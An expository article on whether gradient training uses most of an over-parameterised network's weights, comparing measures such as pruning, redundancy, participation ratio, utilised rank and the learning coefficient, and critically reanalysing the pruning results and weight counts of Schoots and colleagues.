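# Whether gradient training tends to use most of an over-parameterised neural network

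## Networks with more parameters than the task needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts these values until the function performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. Many networks are over-parameterised, meaning they have more parameters than their task needs. Such a network can solve its task equally well with all of its parameters in use or with many of them unused. Standard training methods contain no rule about which should result, so finding out takes theory and experiment. The answer affects how far engineers can shrink a trained network and how hard it is to work out what the network is doing.

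### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is built from units, or neurons. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters. Most of the rest are constants that units add to their sums.

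Units stand in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. The width of a layer is the number of units in it or, in networks that process images, the number of convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. A network with a single layer between input and output, $H$ ReLU units in that layer and one output number fits on a line:

$$f(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} v_h \max(0,\; u_h \cdot x)$$

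Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $u_h$ contains the incoming weights of unit $h$, and $v_h$ is its outgoing weight. Such a network with $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs has $H(d+k)$ weights, so doubling the width $H$ doubles the number of weights. The number grows faster in deeper networks, because doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the connections between them.

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number that is large when the network's outputs on the training examples are far from the right answers and small when they are close. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and then repeats:

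$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the same procedure with a cheaper estimate of the gradient, which it takes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, a very widely used variant, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and from these it gives each weight its own step size. A weight whose gradients are always small can therefore still travel a long way under Adam.

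Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent this has the same effect as adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

Initialisation is the choice of starting values. These are almost always random, within a range that narrows as the layers get wider. The randomness is necessary because two units that start with the same incoming and outgoing weights get the same gradients, so they stay identical unless the training method adds randomness to individual units.

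### Padding and doubling

Many different parameter settings can solve the same task, and an example small enough to check by hand shows how. Let the task be to output the distance of a number $x$ from zero. Two ReLU units are enough, one with incoming weight 1 and one with incoming weight −1, both with outgoing weight 1:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

We can carry this solution over to a network twice as wide, with four units, in two ways. We can keep the two working units and set the new units' weights to zero, which gives the padded network. Or we can duplicate each working unit and give each copy half the original outgoing weight, which gives the doubled network.

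| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Contributions at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Padded | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 4 of 8 |
| Doubled | 1, 1, −1, −1 | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 3 | 8 of 8 |

The three networks give the same output for every $x$, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them, even though the padded network uses half of its weights and the doubled network uses all of them.

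Doubling can also be used to widen a trained network without losing what it has learned. In *Net2Net*, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) did this with an image network by copying a unit's incoming weights to each duplicate and dividing its outgoing weights by the number of copies. They recommended adding a little noise to the duplicates, since exact copies might otherwise never learn different things. Work on growing language models, such as *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), uses the same technique, including the noise.

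The outgoing weights can be split unequally between the copies of a unit. The copies all carry the same value, so only the total of their outgoing weights matters, a condition that *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) derives for networks with any number of layers. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 works as well as one of ½ and ½, as Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. A split of 1 and 0 also works, and the duplicate then contributes nothing, so its incoming weights can take any value, including zero. The doubled network can therefore be changed continuously into the padded one without changing the output. The loss is constant along this path, so its gradient has no component along it. If training tends to end up nearer one end than the other, the reason must be something other than how well the two ends fit the data.

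Other changes to the weights also keep the function the same. Two units in a layer can be swapped, along with their connections, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. In a ReLU network, a unit's incoming weights can also be multiplied by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number.

Different parameter settings of a large network can compute the same function. They can also compute different functions that agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with random ones, and trained ordinary image networks of between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters on the result. The networks fitted the random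 labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Networks that flexible also have settings that label every training image correctly and fail on all other images. The same training procedure mostly avoids those settings when it is given the true labels.

A network can be called over-parameterised if it has more parameters than training examples or, as Sareen and colleagues define it, if it is wider than the function in question requires. These two thresholds can differ widely. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, reduced to 100 pixels each, and found that 32 units were enough to classify every training image correctly. By the formula above, that is 3,520 weights, far fewer than the number of images. Any wider network of this kind has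 weights it does not need to fit the data, even if it still has fewer weights than there are examples. Here, spare capacity means capacity beyond what is needed to fit the training data.

### Hypothesis space, solution and bias

The hypothesis space of an architecture is the set of all functions it can express by some setting of its parameters. The solution of a training run is the parameter setting the run ends with, together with the function the network computes with it. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term parameter-function map, or parameter mapping, for the map that takes each setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes. This map sends the padded and the doubled network to the same function, so a preference for simple functions, which much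 of the literature on deep learning discusses, cannot by itself decide between them.

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one answer when the data allow several. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, distinguish a bias that restricts the hypothesis space from one that ranks the hypotheses in it. A small architecture restricts the space because it cannot express some functions. In a large architecture, the answer depends mostly on the ranking, which can enter in two ways.

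Explicit regularisation adds a term to the objective that favours some fitting solutions over others. The standard example is weight decay, which penalises squared weights. Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists early stopping and gradient-based learning itself among the sources of implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes the aim of the theory as finding a function $R$ such that training ends at a setting with the lowest $R$ among all those with zero loss. In linear regression, gradient descent with very small steps is known to end at the fitting solution closest to where it started. Much less is known about networks with ReLU units.

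Even with weight decay, the padded network in the example above has no advantage over a suitably rescaled doubled network, although its zero weights add nothing to the penalty. The padded network has four weights of size 1, so its sum of squares is 4. The doubled network as first written has a sum of 5, but rescaling each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights both have size $\sqrt{1/2}$ lowers the sum to 4 without changing the function. An argument by Neyshabur and colleagues explains the tie. The lowest penalty at which a ReLU unit can compute a given function is proportional to the product of the norms of its incoming and outgoing weights. Splitting a unit into copies leaves the total of those products unchanged, so a penalty on squared weights can favour small weights overall without favouring a small number of nonzero weights.

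### The hypothesis and the case for expecting the opposite

Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, asked whether training tends to use all of a network's weights even when fewer would do. They compared this possibility to Parkinson's law, which says that work expands to fill the time available. Similarly, a task would expand to occupy all the weights available. The doubled network illustrates this, since it uses twice as many components to produce the same output.

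Their hypothesis is that models have "an implicit inductive bias towards using up a large portion of the ...". They based it on experiments in which they trained networks of different widths, without weight decay, and then removed weights to see how many each network could do without. Because these experiments suggested the hypothesis, they are not an independent test of it. The hypothesis is also only about a large portion of the weights, while the opening question is about all of them. And it attributes the bias to "models", which leaves open whether the bias comes from gradient descent or from the architecture and the starting weights.

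It would have been reasonable to guess that training leaves most of an over-parameterised network unused. Schoots and colleagues point out that a wider network can do anything a narrow one of the same design can do, because the narrow solution can be padded to fit. If training settled on that solution, or another of the same size, a network ten times as wide would need no more weights than the narrow one, and the rest would be surplus. Schoots and colleagues took this as their null hypothesis.

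Trained networks also compress well. In pruning, engineers routinely delete a large share of a network's weights, often the smallest ones, and keep most of its accuracy. In distillation, they train a small network to imitate a large one. Successful distillation does not show that the large network was mostly idle. Schoots and colleagues note that a small imitator indicates roughly how complex the large network's function is, but does not measure how much of the large network took part in computing it. A doubled network, for example, would distil perfectly into one of half its width. Pruning gives more direct evidence of how much of a network is used, as long as nobody retrains the network between deletions, because retraining can replace the original implementation with a new, smaller one.

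Research on training gives the most direct reason for doubt. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, cite a series of earlier studies in which training led to sparse features. They also trained a network of 1,000 hidden units with SGD and weight decay, and the units' incoming weights lined up along a small number of directions. They call this effective width collapse. The collapsed network can still use most of its units, despite what the name suggests, because ReLU units that share a direction are copies of one another up to scale and can all contribute to the output. For example, the four units of the doubled network have only two directions, so its effective width in this sense is two, but it has no idle weight.

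## What it means for a network to use a parameter

Whether the doubled network counts as small or large depends on the measure. In the strictest sense, a network uses a weight if setting that weight alone to zero changes the output on some input of the kind the network handles. This test excludes few weights, because nearly every weight in a trained network has some effect, however slight. It also treats weights one at a time, but a network may do well after losing either one of two similar units and badly after losing both. Researchers therefore use coarser measures, which capture different aspects of use.

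### Three questions about size

The hypothesis that training tends to use most of a network concerns only the size of the learned implementation, meaning how many of a trained network's weights or units take part in producing its output. It is easy to mistake answers to two other questions for evidence about this hypothesis: how small a network could be and still do the task, and how much data the network could fit.

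*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which a network could learn a far larger implementation than the task requires. Each input is a list of $N+1$ binary digits. The first digit is 1 if the other $N$ contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number, and the task is to output the first digit. One hidden unit that copies the first digit is enough. A network could also ignore that digit and work out the answer from the rest, with $2^N$ hidden units that each respond to one possible pattern. Both networks label all the data correctly. For $N = 10$, the second has 1,024 hidden units instead of one, and the method it has learned requires all of them.

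How much data a network could fit depends on its architecture, the data and the training procedure, not on any one trained solution. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured this capacity as effective model complexity, the largest number of examples a network can learn to classify without error. They trained a network on a small sample, then retrained it from new random weights on larger and larger samples until it failed. They repeated each failed run three times with different random seeds and checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, to avoid mistaking unfinished training for a lack of capacity.

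Networks mostly fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, although convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters when the labels were correct. SGD also fitted more examples than full-batch gradient descent with the same architecture. These results measure the maximum number of examples a network can fit. A network that could memorise a million images might use all of its weights or very few of them after training on an easier task.

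### Pruning with and without retraining

Schoots and colleagues measured the learned implementation by magnitude pruning without retraining. After training, they removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, tested the network on held-out images, and repeated this until no weights remained. The effective density is the share of weights left at the first step where accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, 5% in their main results:

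$$\text{effective density} = \frac{|\omega|}{|\theta|}$$

Effective density is $|\omega|/|\theta|$, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights before pruning and $|\omega|$, the core size, is the number left. Effective density and core size can change in opposite directions. For example, if widening a network from 200,000 to 800,000 weights lowers its effective density from 40% to 20%, its core grows from 80,000 to 160,000 weights.

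If a network isn't retrained after pruning, whatever still works was already part of the trained network, but the method assumes that small weights matter least. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that some small weights may be crucial and some large ones unimportant, so a better search might find a smaller working subnetwork in the same network. Rescaling a ReLU unit can also change which weights are pruned without changing what the network computes. Suppose we take the two-unit network that computes the distance from zero, multiply one unit's incoming weight by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The outgoing weight is then 0.1, against 1 for the other unit, so pruning removes it first, although the unit contributes as much to the output as before. The procedure also removes the same share of weights from every layer, so the layer least able to lose weights can determine the result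 for the whole network.

Pruning can remove far more connections when the network is retrained along the way. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, removed the weakest connections of two small image networks in 5,000 equal steps and trained the remaining weights further after each step. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with minimal loss of performance. They report that performance degraded rapidly without this retraining.

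The doubled network shows why the two procedures disagree. If we remove one copy of each working unit, which is half of the weights, the output falls to half its proper value. A little retraining then corrects the output by raising the remaining outgoing weights from ½ to 1. Pruning with retraining would therefore show that half of the weights are unnecessary for the task, even though the doubled network was using all of them.

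The 98% figure thus measures how small a network could be. Pesce and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way for the network to redistribute what it has learned among the remaining parameters. Most weights changed little over any 100 steps, but small changes can add up over 5,000, and the weights changed sharply as the network approached collapse. The researchers also shuffled the connections of a pruned network, keeping the number at each unit the same, and trained the result. It learned, though less well than the original model, whereas an equally small random selection of connections could not be trained at all. Pruning with retraining had apparently found a wiring pattern that is good for learning, which is different from finding the part of the original network responsible for its performance.

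### Deleting units and finding copies

Casper and colleagues call a set of units prunable if the network computes nearly the same function without them. Finding the largest such set is computationally intractable in a big network, so they deleted units at random. They measured the share of units they could delete before the predicted labels changed for 20% of test examples, taking the best of three random draws. They counted changed labels rather than lost accuracy because two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

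Casper and colleagues call a unit redundant if its activity, across the data, is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. To count the non-redundant units, we can write the layer's activities as a matrix with one row per example and one column per unit, and take its rank, which is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. Measured activities are rarely exact combinations, so Casper and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and counted how many directions were needed to explain 95% of the variance.

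A redundant unit may still contribute to the network's output. Removing it without damage requires recomputing the outgoing weights of the remaining units so that they supply what it did. Redundancy, like pruning with retraining, shows that a narrower network could compute nearly the same function, but not whether the present network relies on all of its units.

### How evenly the units share the work

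The participation ratio measures how evenly a quantity is distributed, without deleting anything. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, apply it to the outgoing weights of a layer. For a layer of $n$ units, let $a_j$ be the norm of unit $j$'s outgoing weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{n \sum_j a_j^2}$$

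The ratio is 1 if all the norms are equal and $1/n$ if only one of them is nonzero. Multiplying it by $n$ gives the effective neuron count. Four neurons with norms 3, 1, 1 and 1 have a ratio of $36/48 = 0.75$ and an effective count of 3, although all four contribute. The count measures how evenly the norms are distributed, so it can differ from the number of neurons that contribute.

Sager and colleagues chose outgoing weights because a unit with small ones has little effect on the output, whatever it computes. This choice makes the ratio sensitive to rescaling. If a layer has two units, each with an outgoing weight of 1, its ratio is 1. Dividing the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the ratio to $121/202$, or about 0.6.

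Weighting each norm by the unit's average activity removes this problem, because the two changes cancel. Another version uses the average change in the correct answer's score from deleting each unit on its own. For a standard network with 256 units in the measured layer, trained on modular addition, Sager and colleagues obtained a ratio of 0.60 from the outgoing weights alone, 0.34 with activity included and 0.42 from deletions. The corresponding effective counts are about 154, 87 and 108, so an effective count is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it was computed from.

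### Four networks that compute the same function

Casper and colleagues also constructed three networks that are twice as wide as a given narrow one and compute exactly the same function. These networks show that prunable and redundant units can occur together or separately, so they are a good test for the measures. Suppose the narrow network's last hidden layer has two units with activities $u_1$ and $u_2$, neither a multiple of the other, each with an outgoing weight of 1.

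The first construction duplicates the units and gives the copies outgoing weights of zero. The copies are redundant, and they are also prunable because they don't affect the output. The second adds two units whose activities $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal to the others and to each other, meaning that the product of any such pair averages to zero over the data. Their outgoing weights are also zero, so they are prunable but not redundant. The third duplicates the units and gives one copy an outgoing weight of $\frac{1}{2}(1+b)$ and the other $\frac{1}{2}(1-b)$, for a large number $b$. The two weights add up to 1, so the output is correct, but deleting either copy causes a large error, so these units are redundant but not prunable. The table uses $b = 10$ and includes the doubled network for comparison.

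| Network | Activities | Outgoing weights | Units removable together at no cost | Non-redundant units | Effective neuron count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunable and redundant | u₁, u₂, u₁, u₂ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only prunable | u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only redundant | u₁, u₂, u₁, u₂ | 5.5, 5.5, −4.5, −4.5 | 0 | 2 | 3.96 |
| Doubled | u₁, u₂, u₁, u₂ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

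The effective neuron count distinguishes the networks with idle units from those without. The number of non-redundant units does not, since it is 2 both for a network whose output does not depend on half of its units and for a network that would fail if any one unit were removed. However, the effective count does not detect when units cancel each other out. All four units in the "only redundant" network are in use, in the sense that the output depends on them, but most of what they send forward cancels out.

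Magnitude pruning can overestimate how much of a network is in use. In the "only prunable" network, the weights leading into the idle units can be any size. If they are large, pruning removes the incoming weights of the working units first.

Random deletion also doesn't distinguish idle units from working ones. Deleting 30% of all units at random removes, on average, 30% of the working ones, just as it would in the narrow network. A half-idle network can therefore lose about the same share of its units at random as a narrow one with no idle units, which is twice as many units in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues show that this number also doubles when width doubles in untrained networks, so doubling is a natural baseline for trained ones.

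### One hundred units with equal shares

The measures conflict most when many units each contribute a little. Suppose a layer has 100 units, each of which adds 0.01 to a score, for a total of 1, and the network assigns an image to a class if the score exceeds 0.5. All the units contribute equally, yet we can delete any 49 of them without changing the label, because the score only falls to 0.51.

In a second layer of 100 units, ten units add 0.1 each and the other 90 have outgoing weights of zero. The score stays above 0.5 only if at least six of the ten working units remain. Deleting 30 of the 100 units at random removes five or more of the working units about 14% of the time, which changes the label. Random deletion therefore makes the layer that uses all its units look more redundant than the layer that uses ten.

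Magnitude pruning of the outgoing weights reverses the order of the two layers. In the layer with ten working units, pruning removes the 90 zeros first and can then remove four more weights without changing the label, which leaves 6% of the weights. The layer with equal shares has no small weights, and pruning can remove 49 of them, which leaves 51%. This is much higher than the other layer's figure, but it is still too low because every unit in the layer takes part.

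| | Shared by 100 units | Shared by 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletions of 30 units that change the label | 0% | about 14% |
| Outgoing weights left by magnitude pruning | 51% | 6% |
| Effective neuron count | 100 | 10 |

The number 49 comes from the threshold, not from how the score is divided among the units. With a threshold of 0.9, the layer with equal shares could have lost only nine units. Measuring the score instead of the label would avoid the problem, because each deletion lowers the score by exactly 0.01. Sager and colleagues' trained networks show the same reversal: spread solutions tolerate random deletion better, while concentrated ones allow more pruning. Tolerance of random deletion is evidence of robustness, but it does not by itself show that units are idle.

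### Rank and effective dimension

Some measures count directions instead of weights or units. *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks* (Garg, Koguchi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that the weight matrices of trained networks usually have nearly full rank. This is weak evidence that the networks use all the space available to them, because training starts from random matrices, which almost always have full rank too.

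Garg and colleagues propose an alternative that takes the data into account. For each layer, they find the directions that hold most of the variation in its inputs, for example 99% of the sum of squares, and do the same for its outputs. They then project the weight matrix onto those directions, which discards whatever the weights would do to inputs that never occur. The rank of the projected matrix is the layer's utilised rank. In practice, they keep as few directions as they can without lowering accuracy by more than a set amount, usually 0.1%. The mean layer utilisation is the utilised rank divided by the highest possible rank, averaged over layers.

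For two image transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, utilisation measured by ordinary rank was 94% for the smaller, ViT-B/16, and 81% for the larger, ViT-L/16. Measured by utilised rank, it was 35% and 20%. Utilisation also depends on the data. The networks tested on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, had higher utilisation on CIFAR-100.

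A layer can have a low utilised rank even when it uses most of its weights, because a single direction can be a mixture of all the layer's units, with every weight contributing to it. For example, if each unit in a layer has an exact copy, the layer's outputs vary in at most half as many directions as it has units, even when both copies carry the signal. Utilised rank is a good guide to how far a layer can be compressed by factorising its weights. Garg and colleagues used it this way, then fine-tuned the compressed networks.

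The learning coefficient, which comes from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, applies a similar idea to all the parameters together. Around a trained solution, consider the region of parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be its volume. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume, and up to a logarithmic factor

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

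The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. With two parameters and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the data determine all $d$ parameters in this way, $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks are singular models, in which some changes to the parameters leave the function unchanged, so $\lambda$ is smaller than $d/2$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that such models can be much more compressible than their parameter count suggests.

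Schoots and colleagues propose the learning coefficient as another way to measure a network's "true" size. A small example suggests that it would measure something other than how many parameters the network uses. Take two copies of a unit, keep their incoming weights fixed, and let the outgoing weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ vary. Only their sum matters, so if the correct sum is 1, the loss is proportional to $(v_1 + v_2 - 1)^2$. The region of low loss is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which gives $\lambda = ½$, the value for a single parameter. The coefficient is the same at the split of ½ and ½, where both copies contribute, as at the split of 1 and 0, where only one does. The coefficients could differ if the incoming weights also vary, but they measure how tightly the data constrain the parameters, and weights that share a role are only loosely constrained.

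The measure has practical difficulties too. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a version for the neighbourhood of a particular solution, but *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that its value depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Enlarging the neighbourhood can lower the value but never raise it, because the coefficient of a region is the smallest found anywhere in it. Estimating the coefficient also takes many sampling passes, according to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025).

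### Neurons that suffice

Probing experiments test which units carry a piece of information, and their results can look like a count of the units in use. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on Colored-MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour agreed with the right answer 90% of the time. Its last hidden layer had 32 neurons.

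After training, Li and colleagues froze everything up to that layer and replaced the final layer with two new ones, one trained to classify the digit and the other to classify the colour. They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the new weights and drives many of them to zero. The new digit layer relied on neurons 1, 10 and 27, and the colour layer on neuron 14 alone. They conclude that only four of the 32 neurons took part in extracting features, and that separate groups of neurons represent the digit and the colour.

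Four neurons suffice to recover both features, but the experiment cannot show that the trained network used only those four, because the L1 penalty would select a few neurons even if the network used many. Suppose ten neurons all carried the colour signal, in proportion to one another, and the original final layer added up all ten. The penalty would be lowest if the new readout put all its weight on the neuron with the strongest activity, which needs the smallest weight, and set the other nine to zero. The probe can also select a neuron that the original final layer did not use, such as one of the idle units in the "only prunable" network. Finding out which neurons the network used would require keeping the original final layer, silencing the other 28 neurons and measuring how much the output scores change.

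## The pruning experiment behind the hypothesis

Schoots and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier at several widths and measured how far they could prune each one without retraining. The number of weights the networks needed grew almost as fast as the networks themselves.

### Networks, widths and training

The simplest networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They followed LeNet-300-100, an old design with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 ReLU units, and learned to classify the MNIST digits.

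The other two kinds of network learned CIFAR-10. Conv-2 has two convolutional layers of 64 filters each, then a pooling step that shrinks the image, then two fully connected layers of 256 units each. The residual network, or ResNet, has one convolutional layer followed by three blocks of two convolutional layers each, all with 16 filters. Each block adds its input to its output, so a signal can bypass the block.

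These default widths count as 1x. Schoots and colleagues also multiplied the number of units or filters in every layer by 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5. They could not fit the 5x versions of Conv-2 and the ResNet on a single graphics processor, so only the MLPs cover the full range. The widest MLP is 50 times as wide as the narrowest and has about 81 times as many weights.

They trained the MLPs and ResNets with SGD, and Conv-2 once with Adam and once with Adagrad. Adagrad divides each weight's step by a running total of the size of its past gradients, so the steps shrink as training goes on. They chose the three optimisers because these seemed likely to produce different solutions from the same data and starting weights. None of the runs used weight decay.

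For each width, they used ten random seeds for the starting weights and five for choosing which 5,000 images to hold back for validation, giving 50 combinations. They drew the starting weights from two standard schemes, Glorot and He, for the MLPs and Conv-2 networks, and from Glorot only for the ResNets.

Schoots and colleagues trained the MLPs until the loss reached 0.2, when all of them classified more than 90% of the validation images correctly. They trained the other networks for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training images: 100 with Adam, 25 with Adagrad and 90 for the ResNets. They then went back to the point where the validation loss had been lowest. Networks trained with Adagrad had a similar validation loss at all widths, but those trained with Adam had different accuracies before pruning, so a 5% loss of accuracy was measured from a different starting point at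 each width.

### Predicted and measured densities

Under the null hypothesis, core size does not depend on width. Schoots and colleagues calculated the predicted density by dividing the number of weights left in each pruned 1x network by the total number of weights in a network of another width with the same seeds. They capped the prediction at 100% for networks smaller than the 1x core. The table compares the predictions with the results for the MLPs. The core sizes are the measured densities multiplied by the published weight counts.

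| Width | Weights | Predicted density | Measured density | Core size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% | 16,900 |
| 0.5x | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% | 63,700 |
| 1x | 266,200 | reference | 43.3% | 115,300 |
| 2x | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5x | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% | 621,800 |

The 5x MLPs needed more than five times as many weights as the null hypothesis predicts. Their average core is larger than an entire unpruned 2x network. An entire 0.1x network would be only 1.2% of the size of a 5x network, and Schoots and colleagues found no solution of that size in any 5x network.

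But the prediction of 6.0% is somewhat too low for this way of pruning. Widening an MLP fivefold multiplies the first and last sets of weights by 5, but it multiplies the set between the two hidden layers by 25. If a 5x network contained a padded copy of the 1x core, with 43.3% of the original weights in each set, the copy would fill 8.7% of the first and last sets and 1.7% of the middle one. Because the procedure leaves the same share of every set, it would start to remove working weights once less than 8.7% of each set remained. The same reasoning gives limits at 2x of about 22% for Conv-2 with Adam, 15% for Conv-2 with Adagrad and 27% for the ResNets. Schoots and colleagues measured 36.4%, 29.5% and 54.4%. These results are closer to the limits given here than to their own predictions, especially for Conv-2 with Adam, but all four sets of networks still needed far more weights than a padded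 core would.

They also ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. It gave a p-value below 0.0001 for each of the four sets, as did separate tests of each width against its prediction.

These tests rule out a core of constant size, but they do not show that density is constant. Density clearly varies in the MLPs, where the average falls by 38 percentage points from the narrowest to the widest, while runs at a single width typically vary by about 5 points. Schoots and colleagues call the prunable proportion "largely invariant to model size", which is a fair description of the ResNets but overstates the invariance in the MLPs.

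### How fast the core grows

An exponent shows where the results lie between a constant core and a constant density. If a network has $N$ weights and a core of size $C$, and $C$ grows in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$, then two widths are enough to calculate

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(C_2/C_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is 0 if the core size is constant and 1 if the density is constant. Schoots and colleagues do not report $\alpha$, but it can be calculated from their densities and weight counts. The table compares the narrowest networks of each kind with the widest.

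| Networks | Widths compared | Density | Predicted density at the widest | Growth in weights | Growth in core | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, SGD | 0.1x and 5x | 70.6% to 32.2% | 6.0% | 81-fold | 37-fold | 0.82 |
| Conv-2, Adam | 0.1x and 2x | 77.8% to 36.4% | 11.0% | 320-fold | 150-fold | 0.87 |
| Conv-2, Adagrad | 0.1x and 2x | 55.8% to 29.5% | 7.5% | 320-fold | 169-fold | 0.89 |
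| ResNet, SGD | 0.1x and 2x | 55.0% to 54.4% | 26.4% | 32-fold | 32-fold | 1.00 |

All four exponents are much closer to 1 than to 0. This holds without the narrowest networks, which might distort the exponents because an MLP with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units may have little capacity to spare. Starting from 0.5x instead gives 0.83 for the MLPs, 0.85 for Conv-2 with Adam and 0.97 for Conv-2 with Adagrad.

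The difference between an exponent of 0.82 and 1 matters more at larger scales. At 0.82, doubling the number of weights multiplies the core by about 1.77, so density keeps falling. If the MLP trend continued, a network with 100 times as many weights as the 5x one would have a density of about 14%. Five widths are too few to establish such a trend. But "a large portion of the available parameters" describes networks of the sizes tested, and the MLP results give no reason to expect the same portion in a much larger network.

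### Errors in the published counts

The published ResNet weight counts grow in proportion to width, from 443,122 at 1x to 886,194 at 2x, but they should grow much faster. In a convolutional layer, each filter has a grid of weights for every filter in the layer below. With the usual 3 by 3 grid, a layer of $F$ filters on top of another layer of $F$ filters has $9F^2$ weights, so doubling $F$ quadruples the number of weights.

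The published total seems to count the first convolutional layer once for every pixel position and to leave out the residual blocks. The first layer has 16 filters with 27 weights each, nine for each of three colours, or 432 in all. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel positions, and 432 times 1,024 is 442,368, which is 754 less than the published total. The six layers in the residual blocks would have 13,824 weights between them, far more than the remaining 754. The totals at the other three widths fit the same pattern.

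The Conv-2 totals also fit a formula that counts each convolutional weight 1,024 times. At 1x, Schoots and colleagues report 43.8 million weights, but the network they describe has about 4.3 million.

These errors should not affect the densities. Each pruning step removes 2% of every layer, so the share left after a given number of steps is the same however many weights the layers have. Using ordinary counts barely changes the Conv-2 exponents, and the ResNet exponent stays near 1 because the density is almost the same at every width. However, the absolute core sizes of the convolutional networks and ResNets are unreliable. The null hypothesis's prediction for the 2x ResNet would be about half the published 26.4%, so the measured 54.4% is even further from the prediction.

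One remark by Schoots and colleagues does depend on the counts. The pruning curves of their ResNets overlap across widths while those of their MLPs don't, and in discussing this they point out that widening adds relatively few weights to a ResNet. With ordinary counts, however, doubling the width adds relatively more weights to the ResNet than to the MLP, so the overlap needs another explanation. One possibility is batch normalisation, which rescales every filter's output after each convolutional layer, using averages collected during training. Pruning changes the outputs, so the old averages no longer fit. Unless someone recalculates them, accuracy may collapse early at every width, which would make the measured density too high.

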